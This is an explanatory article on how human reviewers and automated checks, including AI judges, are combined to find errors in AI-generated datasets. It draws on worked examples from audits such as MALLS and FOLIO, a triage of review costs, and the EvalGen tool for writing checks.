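# Human and automated checking of AI-generated data: where human judgement adds value and what it costs

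## What it means to check AI-generated data

AI-generated data are examples, labels, ratings, code or table entries that an AI model produces for training, testing or analysis. Developers use them because people write and label slowly, but there is soon too much for anyone to read. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 hand-written tasks and prompted GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to write more. After filtering, they had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances. One author then read 200 instances to judge their quality.

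Checking AI-generated data means finding out whether they are good enough for their intended use. An automated check does this without a person. It may be a program (a format rule, a unit test, a solver) or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to rate data. A human label is one person's judgement on one item. Projects combine automated checks and human labels in many ways, which differ in how much human work they need and which errors they miss.

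### Five ways an item can be wrong

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 3,000 questions about disaster management. It includes a draft question that a language model wrote from a passage on acid rain. According to the passage, burning fossil fuels in power plants and vehicles contributes significantly to acid rain. The draft question is "What causes acid rain problems?", and the answer options are natural processes, burning coal and oil, water pollution and industrial waste.

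The item is correctly formatted, with a question, four options and one intended answer. It is also factually sound, since the passage supports burning coal and oil as the answer. But its meaning is ambiguous. "Acid rain problems" could refer to the rain or to the damage it does, and "natural processes" is a defensible answer because volcanoes also emit sulphur dioxide. Its fitness for purpose is doubtful too, since many readers could pick the intended answer without the passage, and a question that almost everyone gets right does little to distinguish between test-takers. Nobody can judge the item's place in the whole set from the item alone. Ten near-copies would give acid rain ten times its proper weight, and the set might have no questions on volcanic ash.

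The project's experts rewrote the question to ask for the main human activities behind acid rain. This removed the ambiguity, but one of the new options is natural volcanic emissions, which the word "human" now rules out. The revised question also appears twice among the published examples, once as multiple choice and once as open-ended. The repetition is harmless if the two formats are used as separate tests, but it creates a duplicate if they are pooled.

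From their review logs, Chen and colleagues estimated the rates of faults in multiple-choice drafts at roughly 35% for implausible wrong options, 20% for factual errors and 15% for ambiguous wording. These figures are rough, since the same paper elsewhere gives about 25%, 15–20% and 10–15%. Although most drafts had a valid structure, the experts rewrote 35% of the multiple-choice questions and 45% of the wrong options. A single item can also have several faults. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies errors in AI answers to scholarly questions, assigns every code that applies to an answer, such as one for an omission and another for a factual error.

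### What programs, AI judges and people can check

| Fault | Program | AI judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes, on every item | Yes, with little advantage over a program | Yes, at needless cost |
| Fact | Where it can compute or look up the answer | Often, though it may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the item | Yes, given expertise and a source |
| Meaning | Hardly | Partly | Yes, though readers differ |
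| Fitness for the purpose | Only through a proxy, such as how many models answer correctly | Against written criteria | Yes, if the person knows the purpose |
| Place in the set | Copies, near-copies and counts per category | Duplicates in meaning, among items it reads together | Missing kinds, from a summary; not duplicates among thousands |

*Self-Instruct* used automated filters to check its generated data. They rejected instructions whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one, and dropped those with words such as "image" or "graph" that pointed to material GPT-3 could not process. They also removed exact copies, outputs that repeated the input, and instances with the same input but different outputs. These checks take little enough compute to run on the whole dataset, but they miss many errors. An author then read 200 instances and found that 92% of the instructions described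 a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and 58% of the outputs were correct. Only 54% of the instances were correct in every part. One of the failed instances listed a row of numbers for each of six job candidates (2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for the first), and the task was to identify who had the highest salary. GPT-3 answered "Highest salary", an error that rules about length or overlap cannot catch.

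Wang and colleagues also found a fault in the generated data as a whole rather than in any single item. When GPT-3 wrote examples for detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Each was acceptable alone, but a detector trained on them would learn very little about errors. To address this, they had the model pick the class first and then write an input to match.

An AI judge can read for meaning, so it could handle the salary example, but its own errors are harder to predict. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated patients from a mass-casualty exercise, scored for severity from 1 to 4. One is a six-year-old with no breathing and no pulse. The other is a child who is breathing, has a pulse and makes eye contact, but is bleeding from the ears. GPT-4.1 gave both a 4, while clinicians gave the first a 4 and the second a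 2. The paper attributes such inconsistencies partly to scoring each record in isolation, when severity in triage depends on who else is waiting.

Some projects therefore use several checks in sequence. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of factual recall in language models, used an automated generator to write paraphrases and false answers for each question. A separate automated verifier tested whether the paraphrases kept the right answer and whether the false answers were false. Two authors then reviewed all 690 items in the main experiments without seeing how the models had performed on them. A later quality check still corrected eight labels on five items.

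### Human in the loop and mixed initiative

In a human-in-the-loop process, people approve, correct or supply some of the judgements, and the rest is automated. Papers differ on how much the term covers. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) includes human oversight at any stage, from collecting data to running the finished model. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) reserves the term for systems that work alone and pass exceptions to a person, and uses "AI in the loop" when an expert leads and the AI assists.

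In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software may start a step, such as proposing a criterion, asking for a label or revising a check. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), one of the best-known accounts, describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read each opened message and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in a middle range, and drafted an appointment for the user to edit when it was high. The user could also invoke or dismiss it directly.

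Later writers define mixed initiative differently. Jiang and Arkin (2015) cite a definition by the computer scientist James Allen in which, in the most general case, the parties negotiate their roles as the work proceeds. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) quotes a stricter test from robotics, under which initiative is mixed only when each member has the authority to intervene and take control. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) applies the term to validation in which the system makes proposals and the person judges them. That arrangement would pass the robotics test only if the person could also initiate actions.

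A person who only approves items in a queue is in the loop but cannot take the initiative. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* describes a caller in a similar position, who phones an automated pizza line and answers its questions about size, topping and crust. The order cannot go ahead without the caller, but the caller does not direct the exchange. Likewise, a queue reviewer cannot pull out an item that the system did not send, add a new category of error, or change the rule that filled the queue. Attune, the scoring tool that Chopra and colleagues built, lets the user do these things. It compares records with one another and proposes criteria and rules. The user can move a record to another score or rewrite a rule, and Attune then scores the records again.

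The distinction matters in practice because people's standards often change as they grade outputs (criteria drift), and a reviewer without initiative has no way to apply what they have learned. Such a reviewer may also be prone to anchoring, which means being swayed towards an answer already on the screen.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Any checker can make two kinds of mistake, passing a faulty item or rejecting a sound one, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them. If "faulty" is the positive finding, sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the check marks faulty, and specificity is the share of sound items that it marks sound.

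Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are faulty and that an AI judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 80 of the faulty items and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than half of its 170 flags are right. Its overall accuracy is 89%, lower than the 90% of a judge that never flags anything and so finds no faulty items. With a sample of human labels, an analyst can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and use them to correct its totals.

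Both rates need a true answer to score against. Where none exists, researchers commonly have two people label the same items and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters the raters when one label dominates, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 items and each calls 90% of them good. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because the raters agree mostly on good items. Both call 85 items good and 5 bad, and they split on the other 10, so they agree on only 5 of the 15 items that at least one of them rejected. If each rater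 had called half the items good, the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa also depends on how finely evaluators are asked to grade. In *Self-Instruct*, two evaluators graded model responses on four levels with a kappa of 0.58, which rose to 0.75 when the levels were merged into acceptable and unacceptable. *ListQA* (2026), which presents a set of questions about lists of facts, notes that kappa is not useful when each annotator writes a different item. It instead reports an audit of 481 finished questions against the source tables. The audit found errors in 8, mostly from ambiguous framing, although a second person had already validated every question.

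### When the reference is wrong, or people disagree

A human label becomes a reference label when researchers score other judgements against it, but it may be wrong. The physicists who audited existing tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore checked the problem and its reference solution first. If they found no error in either, they decided whether the model or the grader had made the mistake. If they found one, they recorded it as an error in the test itself, and for two of the tests they corrected the problem or the solution where they could.

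Human reviewers do not always check the source facts. In *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests models with misleading context, both annotators passed 149 of 150 sampled items, but the protocol had them assume that the source facts were correct. *DisastQA* contains a small example of what reviewers can miss. A passage on electronic waste in India gives the shares of three categories as 42%, 34% and "the remaining 14%", which add up to 90%. The experts' reference answer repeats the three figures. A program that summed them would have flagged the discrepancy.

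Some questions have no single right label. In *An Instruction-tuned Model for English Language Proficiency Assessments* (2024), pairs of experts judged generated test material. Their agreement scores were 0.93 on the type of instruction, 0.78 on whether the output was correct, and 0.49 on whether the example was valid and ready for use. Most disputes on the last question were over whether a valid example still needed editing, which competent people can judge differently.

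*VariErr NLI* (2024) shows how to tell such differences from mistakes. Four annotators labelled the relation between two sentences, such as contradiction, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error only if the people who gave it reject every explanation they wrote for it. A minority label remains a legitimate reading if the annotator who gave it still stands by it. The method requires a second round of work and relies on annotators admitting their mistakes.

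### When reviewing an item pays

A review costs money on every item and earns it back only on the wrong ones that the reviewer catches. The basic rule is to review an item when

(chance it is wrong) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (cost of the error) > cost of the review.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, an error costs $50 and a review costs $2. If 4% of items are wrong, a review saves 0.04 × 0.8 × $50 = $1.60 on average, which is less than it costs. The average saving rises to $4 if 10% are wrong, and reviewing breaks even at 5%. Horvitz derived the same kind of threshold for LookOut, where acting becomes better than not acting once the probability that the user wants help passes a value that depends on how good or bad each outcome would be.

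An automated check changes the costs and benefits of human review because it sorts items by their chance of being wrong. In the invented example above, 10% of the 1,000 items are faulty, and reviewing them all costs $2,000 and prevents $4,000 of errors. But the judge flags 170 items, of which 47% are faulty, while only 2.4% of the other 830 are faulty, which is below the break-even rate for review. Reviewing just the flagged items costs $340 and prevents $3,200 of errors. The gain from this triage assumes that the judge costs almost nothing and that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged items as on any others.

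The simple rule leaves out the errors a reviewer can introduce. If the same reviewer also spoiled 2% of sound items, at a cost of $50 per spoiled item, the break-even error rate would rise from 5% to about 7%.

The harm an error does is usually the hardest figure to supply, and it depends on how the data is used. *OSReward* (2026), a test for AI judges of computer-use agents, argues that each evaluation item must be trustworthy by itself, but training items need not be. Its annotators wrote about 1,500 candidate instructions and kept about 800. Results from *Self-Instruct* support the claim about training data. Barely half of its sampled instances were fully valid, and an answer key of the same quality would be wrong on about four items in ten. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers.

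## Directing experts to likely errors in the MALLS and FOLIO datasets

MALLS is a dataset of English sentences paired with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language that programs can reason with. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote both the sentences and the formulas in 2023. The current release has about 28,000 pairs, and its makers said that people had checked 1,000 of them. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello and colleagues had two reviewers audit 100 of those 1,000. The reviewers found 42 wrong formulas and marked 51 sentences as ambiguous.

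Repeating such an audit on all 28,000 pairs would take a lot of expert time. Brunello and colleagues therefore tested a process in which a language model checks every pair first, and experts then review the pairs in an order based on its verdicts. The model also rewrites the formulas it rejects, and on MALLS most of the improvement comes from these rewrites.

### What the original checks missed

One of the audited sentences is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." GPT-4 translated it as

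∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)))

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula therefore means that every relaxing vacation has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, which is the wrong way round. A restful week in a dull town would violate the formula but not the sentence. A miserable trip with fine scenery and plenty to do would violate the sentence but not the formula. The reviewers corrected it to

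∀x (Vacation(x) → ((BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)) → Relaxing(x)))

The automated checks on MALLS could not have caught the reversed formula, because it is grammatical and uses the words of the sentence it translates. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe two of these checks in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models*. A parser deleted formulas that broke the grammar of first-order logic, and a second program rejected formulas whose terms overlapped too little with the words of the sentence. Of the 42 faults in the audit, 3 were in syntax and 39 in meaning.

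Yang and colleagues considered manual checking the best way to ensure that each formula matches its sentence, but could not afford it for a dataset the size of MALLS. They called the labels "silver" and advised training on them but evaluating on a better dataset.

The way GPT-4 generated the MALLS pairs may also have spread mistakes. Each prompt included five example pairs, taken at first from a human-written dataset and later from GPT-4's earlier output. If 42% of those earlier pairs were wrong, as in the audit, the chance that five examples drawn from them were all correct was 0.58⁵, or about 7%.

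The ambiguous sentences are a separate problem. "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow a pet that is both. A sentence of the form "an organization is non-profit if …" may give one sufficient condition or a full definition. The reviewers sorted these sentences into six recurring kinds and adopted a convention for each, such as reading "either … or" as exclusive. Other conventions would be defensible and could change which formulas count as wrong.

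### Errors in a dataset that people wrote

The same reviewers audited part of FOLIO, which people wrote and checked. Each FOLIO story is a short set of premises, with conclusions that are true, false or unknown given those premises. Every sentence has a formula. Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, report 980 hours of work by students and researchers with training in logic. They screened every story for factual errors and bias, and rewrote the 39.2% in which they found a problem. They also checked whether each formula matched its sentence, and ran the formulas through an inference engine, a program that tests what follows from a set of premises.

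Even so, 117 of the 275 audited FOLIO items (42.5%) had wrong formulas. That is almost the same rate as in MALLS, but each MALLS item is a single sentence. The FOLIO items are 202 single-sentence conclusions and 73 stories of about six sentences each, and one bad sentence makes a whole story wrong. Brunello and colleagues put the total at about 640 sentences. If each faulty item had exactly one bad sentence, 18% of the sentences would be wrong. The true figure is higher if some stories had several, but FOLIO's formulas are probably still more accurate per sentence than GPT-4's in MALLS.

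In one faulty story, about a school club member named Bonnie, her name appears in the formulas as both "bonnie" and "bonne", and one premise uses "highSchoolDance" where another uses "highSchoolDances". An inference engine treats these variants as unrelated symbols, so it cannot complete a deduction that requires them to match. It therefore cannot determine whether Bonnie performs in talent shows, but this result matches the correct label for that conclusion, which is "Uncertain". This helps to explain how FOLIO could pass a check on its labels, in which reviewers found only 8.4% wrong, despite having so many faulty formulas.

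The errors matter when people use these formulas as an answer key. A flawless translator would score only about 58% against the original MALLS formulas. Brunello and colleagues scored Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini against the original and corrected formulas, and measured accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points when only the key changed. Coding benchmarks with flawed tests have the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on MALLS to correct translations by GPT-3.5, and the pair scored 0.849 on FOLIO, against 0.855 for GPT-4. That suggests silver data can be good enough for training, but the test treated FOLIO, which also contains errors, as the gold standard.

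The audit is not exact. The share of formulas judged wrong was 36% for MALLS and 39% for FOLIO in the paper's first version, and about 42% for both in the revision. According to the note on the Bonnie story, the final correction removed stray parentheses that an earlier reviewer had added. Brunello and colleagues accept that some mistakes may remain and that the counts could change again. However, the reviewers did not see the outputs of the models under test, so those outputs could not influence their corrections.

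### How the triage works

For each item, the model receives the sentence, a candidate formula, and a list of permitted symbols with their meanings, such as Tet(x) for "x is a tetrahedron". The list is necessary because two correct formulas with different names for the same thing would look different to a solver. The model then gives one of three verdicts:

- "yes" if the formula captures the sentence as well as the permitted symbols allow;
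- "no" if it is wrong or incomplete;
- "?" if the sentence is ambiguous or the model is unsure.

When the model outputs "no" or "?", it also writes a replacement formula. For an ambiguous sentence, the replacement should express the other reading. The replacement enters the dataset as the proposed formula and stays unless a person changes it.

Brunello and colleagues tried two versions of this process. In the checking pipeline, the model judges the formula already in the dataset. In the translating pipeline, it ignores that formula, writes its own translation of the sentence, and then judges that translation.

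The person reviews the model's malformed answers first, because they contain no usable verdict. The items marked "?" come next, then "no", and finally "yes", ordered from least to most likely to have a correct proposed formula. In the checking pipeline, the proposed formulas were right for 28% of the "?" items, 51% of the "no" items and 93% of the "yes" items, averaged over all models and datasets.

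Reviewing the longest sentences or formulas first is simpler, and errors are more common in them. This did better than random order, but much worse than ordering by the verdicts. More suspicious prompts did not help. With Gemma, instructions to assume that a formula was wrong until a search for flaws had failed, or to answer "?" at any doubt, gave significantly worse results than neutral ones, probably because they placed more sound formulas earlier in the review order.

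In these experiments, Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer rather than having a person work through the queue. The simulated reviewer corrected every faulty item it checked, and the researchers tracked the dataset's accuracy as the share of reviewed items grew. FOLIO's history suggests that real reviewers would do worse.

The review shares also leave out the work of preparing the symbol lists. In the released data, the symbols come from the corrected formulas, so the lists may contain hints that the model would not have on a new dataset. For the Bonnie story, a list with only one spelling of her name would make the other spelling easy to spot.

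### How much the reviewer and the rewrites contribute

To reach 90% accuracy using the checking pipeline with Gemma, the best of the three models, the simulated reviewer had to see about 20% of the items in FOLIO and about 5% of those in the MALLS subset. Without guidance, the reviewer would have had to see about 76% of the items in each.

The unguided figure follows from the error rate. If 42.5% of items are wrong and a perfect reviewer reads a random share h of them, the share of wrong items left is

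0.425 × (1 − h).

For this to fall to 10%, h must be about 76% (1 − 0.10/0.425). Random review is inefficient because the reviewer spends more than half of the time on items that were already right.

Better ordering alone cannot explain why reviewing 5% of the formulas is enough. The MALLS subset starts with 58 correct formulas out of 100 and needs 90, so a reviewer would have to correct 32 even if every formula reviewed were faulty. Reviewing 5% allows at most five repairs. The model's rewrites, which nobody has checked at that stage, must supply at least the other 27 points, so at least 85 formulas were already right before the reviewer began. On FOLIO, the reviewer can supply at most 20 of the 32.5 points needed.

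The paper's later results support this reading. Gemma answered "yes" for about half of the items, and more than 97% of those formulas were correct. For MALLS, that is about 49 out of 50. To reach 85 in total, about 36 of the other 50 formulas must also have been correct before review, presumably most of them because they had been rewritten.

The results for the other models support the same conclusion. The table below gives the share of each model's own translations that were right, calculated from the amount of random review they would need. The review shares are for the checking pipeline, using the prompt that did best overall for each model and dataset.

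| Model | FOLIO: own translations right | FOLIO: reviewed to reach 90% | MALLS: own translations right | MALLS: reviewed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 17% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59% | 40% | 68% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 46% | 57% | 37% |

GPT-4o-mini translated the MALLS sentences about as badly as GPT-4 had in 2023. With its help, a reviewer would still have to read 37% of the items, more than the 32% they would have to read if the items were perfectly ordered and none were rewritten. Gemma translated 86% of the sentences correctly from scratch. Much of the repair to MALLS therefore consists of replacing an older model's work with a newer one's. This is a good way to improve a dataset, but it is different from directing experts to errors, and it depends on having a much better model than the one that wrote the data.

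The choice of prompt matters too. The 5% figure for MALLS applies to the six prompts that worked well with Gemma. The best prompt required 1% and the second best 8%, a difference of seven formulas in a subset of 100.

Rewriting can also introduce errors into correct data. To measure this, Brunello and colleagues used GGC, a control set of 213 items about geometric objects in Tarski's World, a program for teaching logic. People had verified its formulas, so any change of meaning was a mistake. The checking pipeline lowered accuracy on GGC by at most 5% with any of the three models. That is a small loss on a dataset where 42% of the items are wrong, but it could outweigh the gains on one where only 3% are.

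### Errors that the model accepts

A reviewer who stops before the "yes" items misses the errors among them. Under 3% of the formulas Gemma accepted were wrong, but the average across all three models was about 10% for FOLIO and MALLS, so the other two models must have done worse. Including GGC lowers the average to 7%, because every accepted formula in that dataset is right by construction.

Triage in other fields has missed a larger share of errors. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in handwriting transcriptions, which raise the same problem although they are not AI-generated. They trained a recognition model on each dataset and compared its output for every line with the existing transcription. A line went to a reviewer if the character error rate between the two exceeded 25%. In two of the datasets, this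 sent about 10% of the test lines to review. It missed 29 of 86 wrong labels in Ajami, which contains West African manuscripts, and 39 of 126 in Muharaf, which contains historical Arabic ones.

Reviewing more lines would have helped very little. With a threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the Ajami reviewers would have read about 39 more lines and found two more wrong labels. Most of the missed lines held isolated numerals that did not belong in an Arabic-script dataset. The recognition model could read these numerals well, so its reading matched the label and gave no sign of an error. A simple program that searches for them would probably find more of these errors than reviewing extra lines would.

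Stronger AI judges can still miss errors that people find. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in collections of photographs, and counted an image as mislabelled when both models judged it to be. On random images from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the models caught 47% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a collection of images that an earlier classifier had got wrong, a person who labelled 140 images without seeing any model's output found about 14 wrong labels, of which the two models had caught one.

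Guo had tried to correct for the judges' errors by measuring them on four other sets of ImageNet images. After that correction, the estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A was between 0% and 3%, while the human labels put it at 10%. The human figure is uncertain because it rests on one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 sampled images, but the human labels on ImageNet-A itself exposed the problem.

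The same study shows that a triage rule can be precise and still miss most errors. Of the images that every classifier in a group of 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all ImageNet validation images. Reviewing only those images would be efficient, but they contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. The rest are on images where at least one classifier's prediction matched the wrong label.

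The remedy is to have a person also check a random sample of the accepted items. Suppose a model accepts half of MALLS, or 14,000 formulas. If 3% of those are wrong, 420 errors remain in the dataset, and if 10% are wrong, 1,400 remain. A reviewer who reads 300 accepted formulas at random should find about 9 errors in the first case and 30 in the second, which is enough to distinguish the two rates. The audit of the MALLS subset cannot distinguish them, because Gemma accepted only about 50 of its formulas. A single error among 50 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 10%.

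A random audit would correct only about 9 of the 420 errors, but it would show whether the accepted items are good enough for their purpose and what kinds of mistake the model overlooks. If several of the errors it found were reversed conditions, for example, the model could recheck every sentence that contains "if". Brunello and colleagues' method relies on models rarely rejecting correct formulas, and they recommend a similar check of this on a smaller human-labelled sample before using a new dataset or model.

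### Checks that do not depend on an AI judge's reading

Adding checks that fail for different reasons can also reduce the blind spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) does this for mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

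Their method begins with two readings by AI models. In the first, a model compares the Lean statement directly with the original mathematics. In the second, one model translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and another compares the translation with the source. A numerical check then tests whether the statement holds at sample points, where possible. Finally, a vacuity check looks for statements that are empty or trivially true. When a proof is available, this check replaces the conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

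The vacuity check caught an error that every AI judge in the comparison had missed. The source listed the zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased, which is impossible for a complete list. Lean accepted the proof because the assumptions were contradictory.

Mei and Douglas measured the blind spot, the share of accepted statements that were wrong. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, it fell from 14.8% with GPT-5.5 as the only judge to 9.2% with all the checks together, while the share of correct statements flagged rose from 8.0% to 14.7%. On their own collection of formulas for special functions, the blind spot fell from 15.7% to 4.8%, but the share of correct statements flagged rose from 17.6% to 45.1%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how much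 work a review takes. The second comparison is also biased in the method's favour, because the test set included 76 past errors that the numerical or vacuity check had originally found.

Experts then reviewed flagged statements that the datasets treated as correct. In RLM25, which comes from research-level projects, the numerical check raised 12 flags. The paper's text counts 8 of these as real defects, but its table lists 7 defects and 4 false alarms. Errors in adapting the checker to the projects' data structures caused the false alarms. The AI readings had flagged 205 defective statements in the same dataset. Adding the numerical and vacuity checks produced six more flags, all false alarms.

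The results were very different in Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems labelled by an AI judge. The numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and the experts found real defects in all 41. The AI readings alone had found 27 defects among statements with that label, and all the checks together found 61. Most of the additional defects were in the original mathematics, not the translation. One problem included the false claim that a certain error is always at most C|z|² for some fixed number C. In a simple case the error equals |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. The Lean version translated this claim faithfully, so a judge looking only for translation errors would find none.

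Numerical checks test a limited number of points, so they can miss a statement that fails only at an isolated value or covers a narrower range than the source. They also cannot be applied to MALLS's sentences about vacations and non-profit organizations, which contain nothing to calculate. A logic solver could test the MALLS formulas for contradictions and empty statements, but the reversed vacation formula would pass because it is consistent, even though its meaning differs from that of the sentence.

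## Writing checks together with a model in EvalGen

Experts could correct MALLS because each formula has a sentence to match, but many AI outputs have no such standard. A developer who generates hundreds of product descriptions must first decide what makes one bad, then write checks for it that can run on all of them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for doing both. A language model suggests criteria and writes checks, while the user edits the criteria and grades a few outputs. When nine practitioners tried it, grading changed their idea of a good output. The researchers call this criteria drift, and it is a problem for any project that writes its rubric before anyone has read the data.

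### From a prompt to a set of checks

EvalGen is an extension of ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. In the study, GPT-3.5-Turbo was prompted to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Users can start by asking EvalGen for suggested criteria, writing their own, or grading at least five outputs.

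GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, such as a limit on length. The user can reword, delete or add criteria, and choose whether code or an AI judge tests each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, because some of its code calls functions that do not exist and some candidates fit the user's intention better than others. Each candidate passes or fails an output. EvalGen runs the candidates on every output as it arrives and discards any candidate that crashes.

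Meanwhile, the user grades each output as a whole, as good or bad. When the user stops, EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the grades. A report card shows how well the chosen checks did, and the user can then run them on all 100 outputs.

### Coverage, false failures and alignment

EvalGen measures the match with two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. If "bad" is the positive finding, coverage is the sensitivity of the whole set of checks, and the false failure rate is one minus its specificity. Alignment combines them as a harmonic mean:

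alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Suppose a user grades ten outputs from the tweet task, marking 1 to 4 bad and 5 to 10 good. A length check fails outputs 1 and 2. A second check, which requires every extracted entity to be a proper noun, fails outputs 2, 3 and 5.

| Checks in use | Bad outputs failed | Good outputs failed | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
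|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Proper nouns | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 50% | 17% | 0.63 |
| Both | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% | 0.79 |

The alignment of both checks together is 2 × 0.75 × 0.833 / (0.75 + 0.833) = 0.79. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so a check that fails every output has 100% coverage but an alignment of 0.

An output fails if it fails any one check, so adding checks can only raise the false failure rate (the share of good outputs that fail) or leave it unchanged. EvalGen therefore lets the user cap this rate, and the cap in the study was 20%. With six good outputs, one false failure (17%) is within the cap but two (33%) are not, so a single grade can decide whether EvalGen keeps a check. The report card is also likely to be too favourable, because EvalGen scores the checks on the same grades it used to choose them.

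### Which outputs the user sees

A few outputs chosen at random may include hardly any bad ones, so EvalGen instead scores every output by adding up the pass rates of the candidate checks it fails. (The paper's formula uses the checks an output passes, but the explanation only makes sense for those it fails.) Failing a check that 95% of outputs pass adds 0.95 to the score and suggests a real fault, whereas failing one that only 10% pass adds 0.10 and is weaker evidence, because that check fails nearly every output.

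EvalGen alternates between the outputs with the highest and lowest scores, so that the user sees a mixture of bad and good ones. Shankar and colleagues compared this with selecting outputs at random, always taking the highest score, and always taking the lowest, using 16 grades per trial. With random selection, alignment varied widely between trials. The three score-based methods did better, but alternating was not consistently the best.

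### The comparison with SPADE

EvalGen adapts the method of an earlier tool, SPADE, which takes its criteria from a prompt's editing history. Developers often edit a prompt because something has gone wrong (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024, *SPADE*). If someone adds "not exceeding 100 words" to a prompt for film recommendations, the outputs were probably too long, and a word-count check would catch the same fault later.

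SPADE has GPT-4 turn each edit into candidate checks, often producing more than 50 from a few edits. It then uses integer programming, a method for optimising whole-number choices, to find the smallest set of checks that catches the known bad outputs without exceeding a limit on false failures. On nine real applications, the selected sets had 14% fewer checks and a 21% lower false failure rate than those from simpler methods. Developers have used its public version, which only generates the candidates, for more than 2,000 applications.

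The EvalGen researchers compared their tool with SPADE on two tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted information, excluding personal details, from 84 medical consultations and wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, and EvalGen received 16 per task.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
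| Checks selected | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

EvalGen matched or beat SPADE with fewer checks and far fewer graded outputs. On the product task, one of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used an AI judge to test whether the description was entirely positive. But neither tool produced checks accurate enough to run unsupervised. Both tools missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs on the medical task and wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones on the product task.

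The comparison may also favour EvalGen because the researchers wrote its criteria themselves, and two of them had decided which outputs were bad. An ordinary user who is still working out what they want would not have that advantage.

### What nine practitioners did with it

All nine participants had experience building products with language models, and they had up to 40 minutes to create checks for the tweet task. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Most still deleted some and added one or two of their own. Participants were more divided on whether the finished checks matched their grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a median of 4.

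Some mismatches came from wording that people understood differently. All nine participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the extracted entities. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which searched the output for the "#" character. The code suited the second participant but not the first, and further grading could not help because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation. A better model than GPT-4 might not have helped either, since both interpretations fit the wording.

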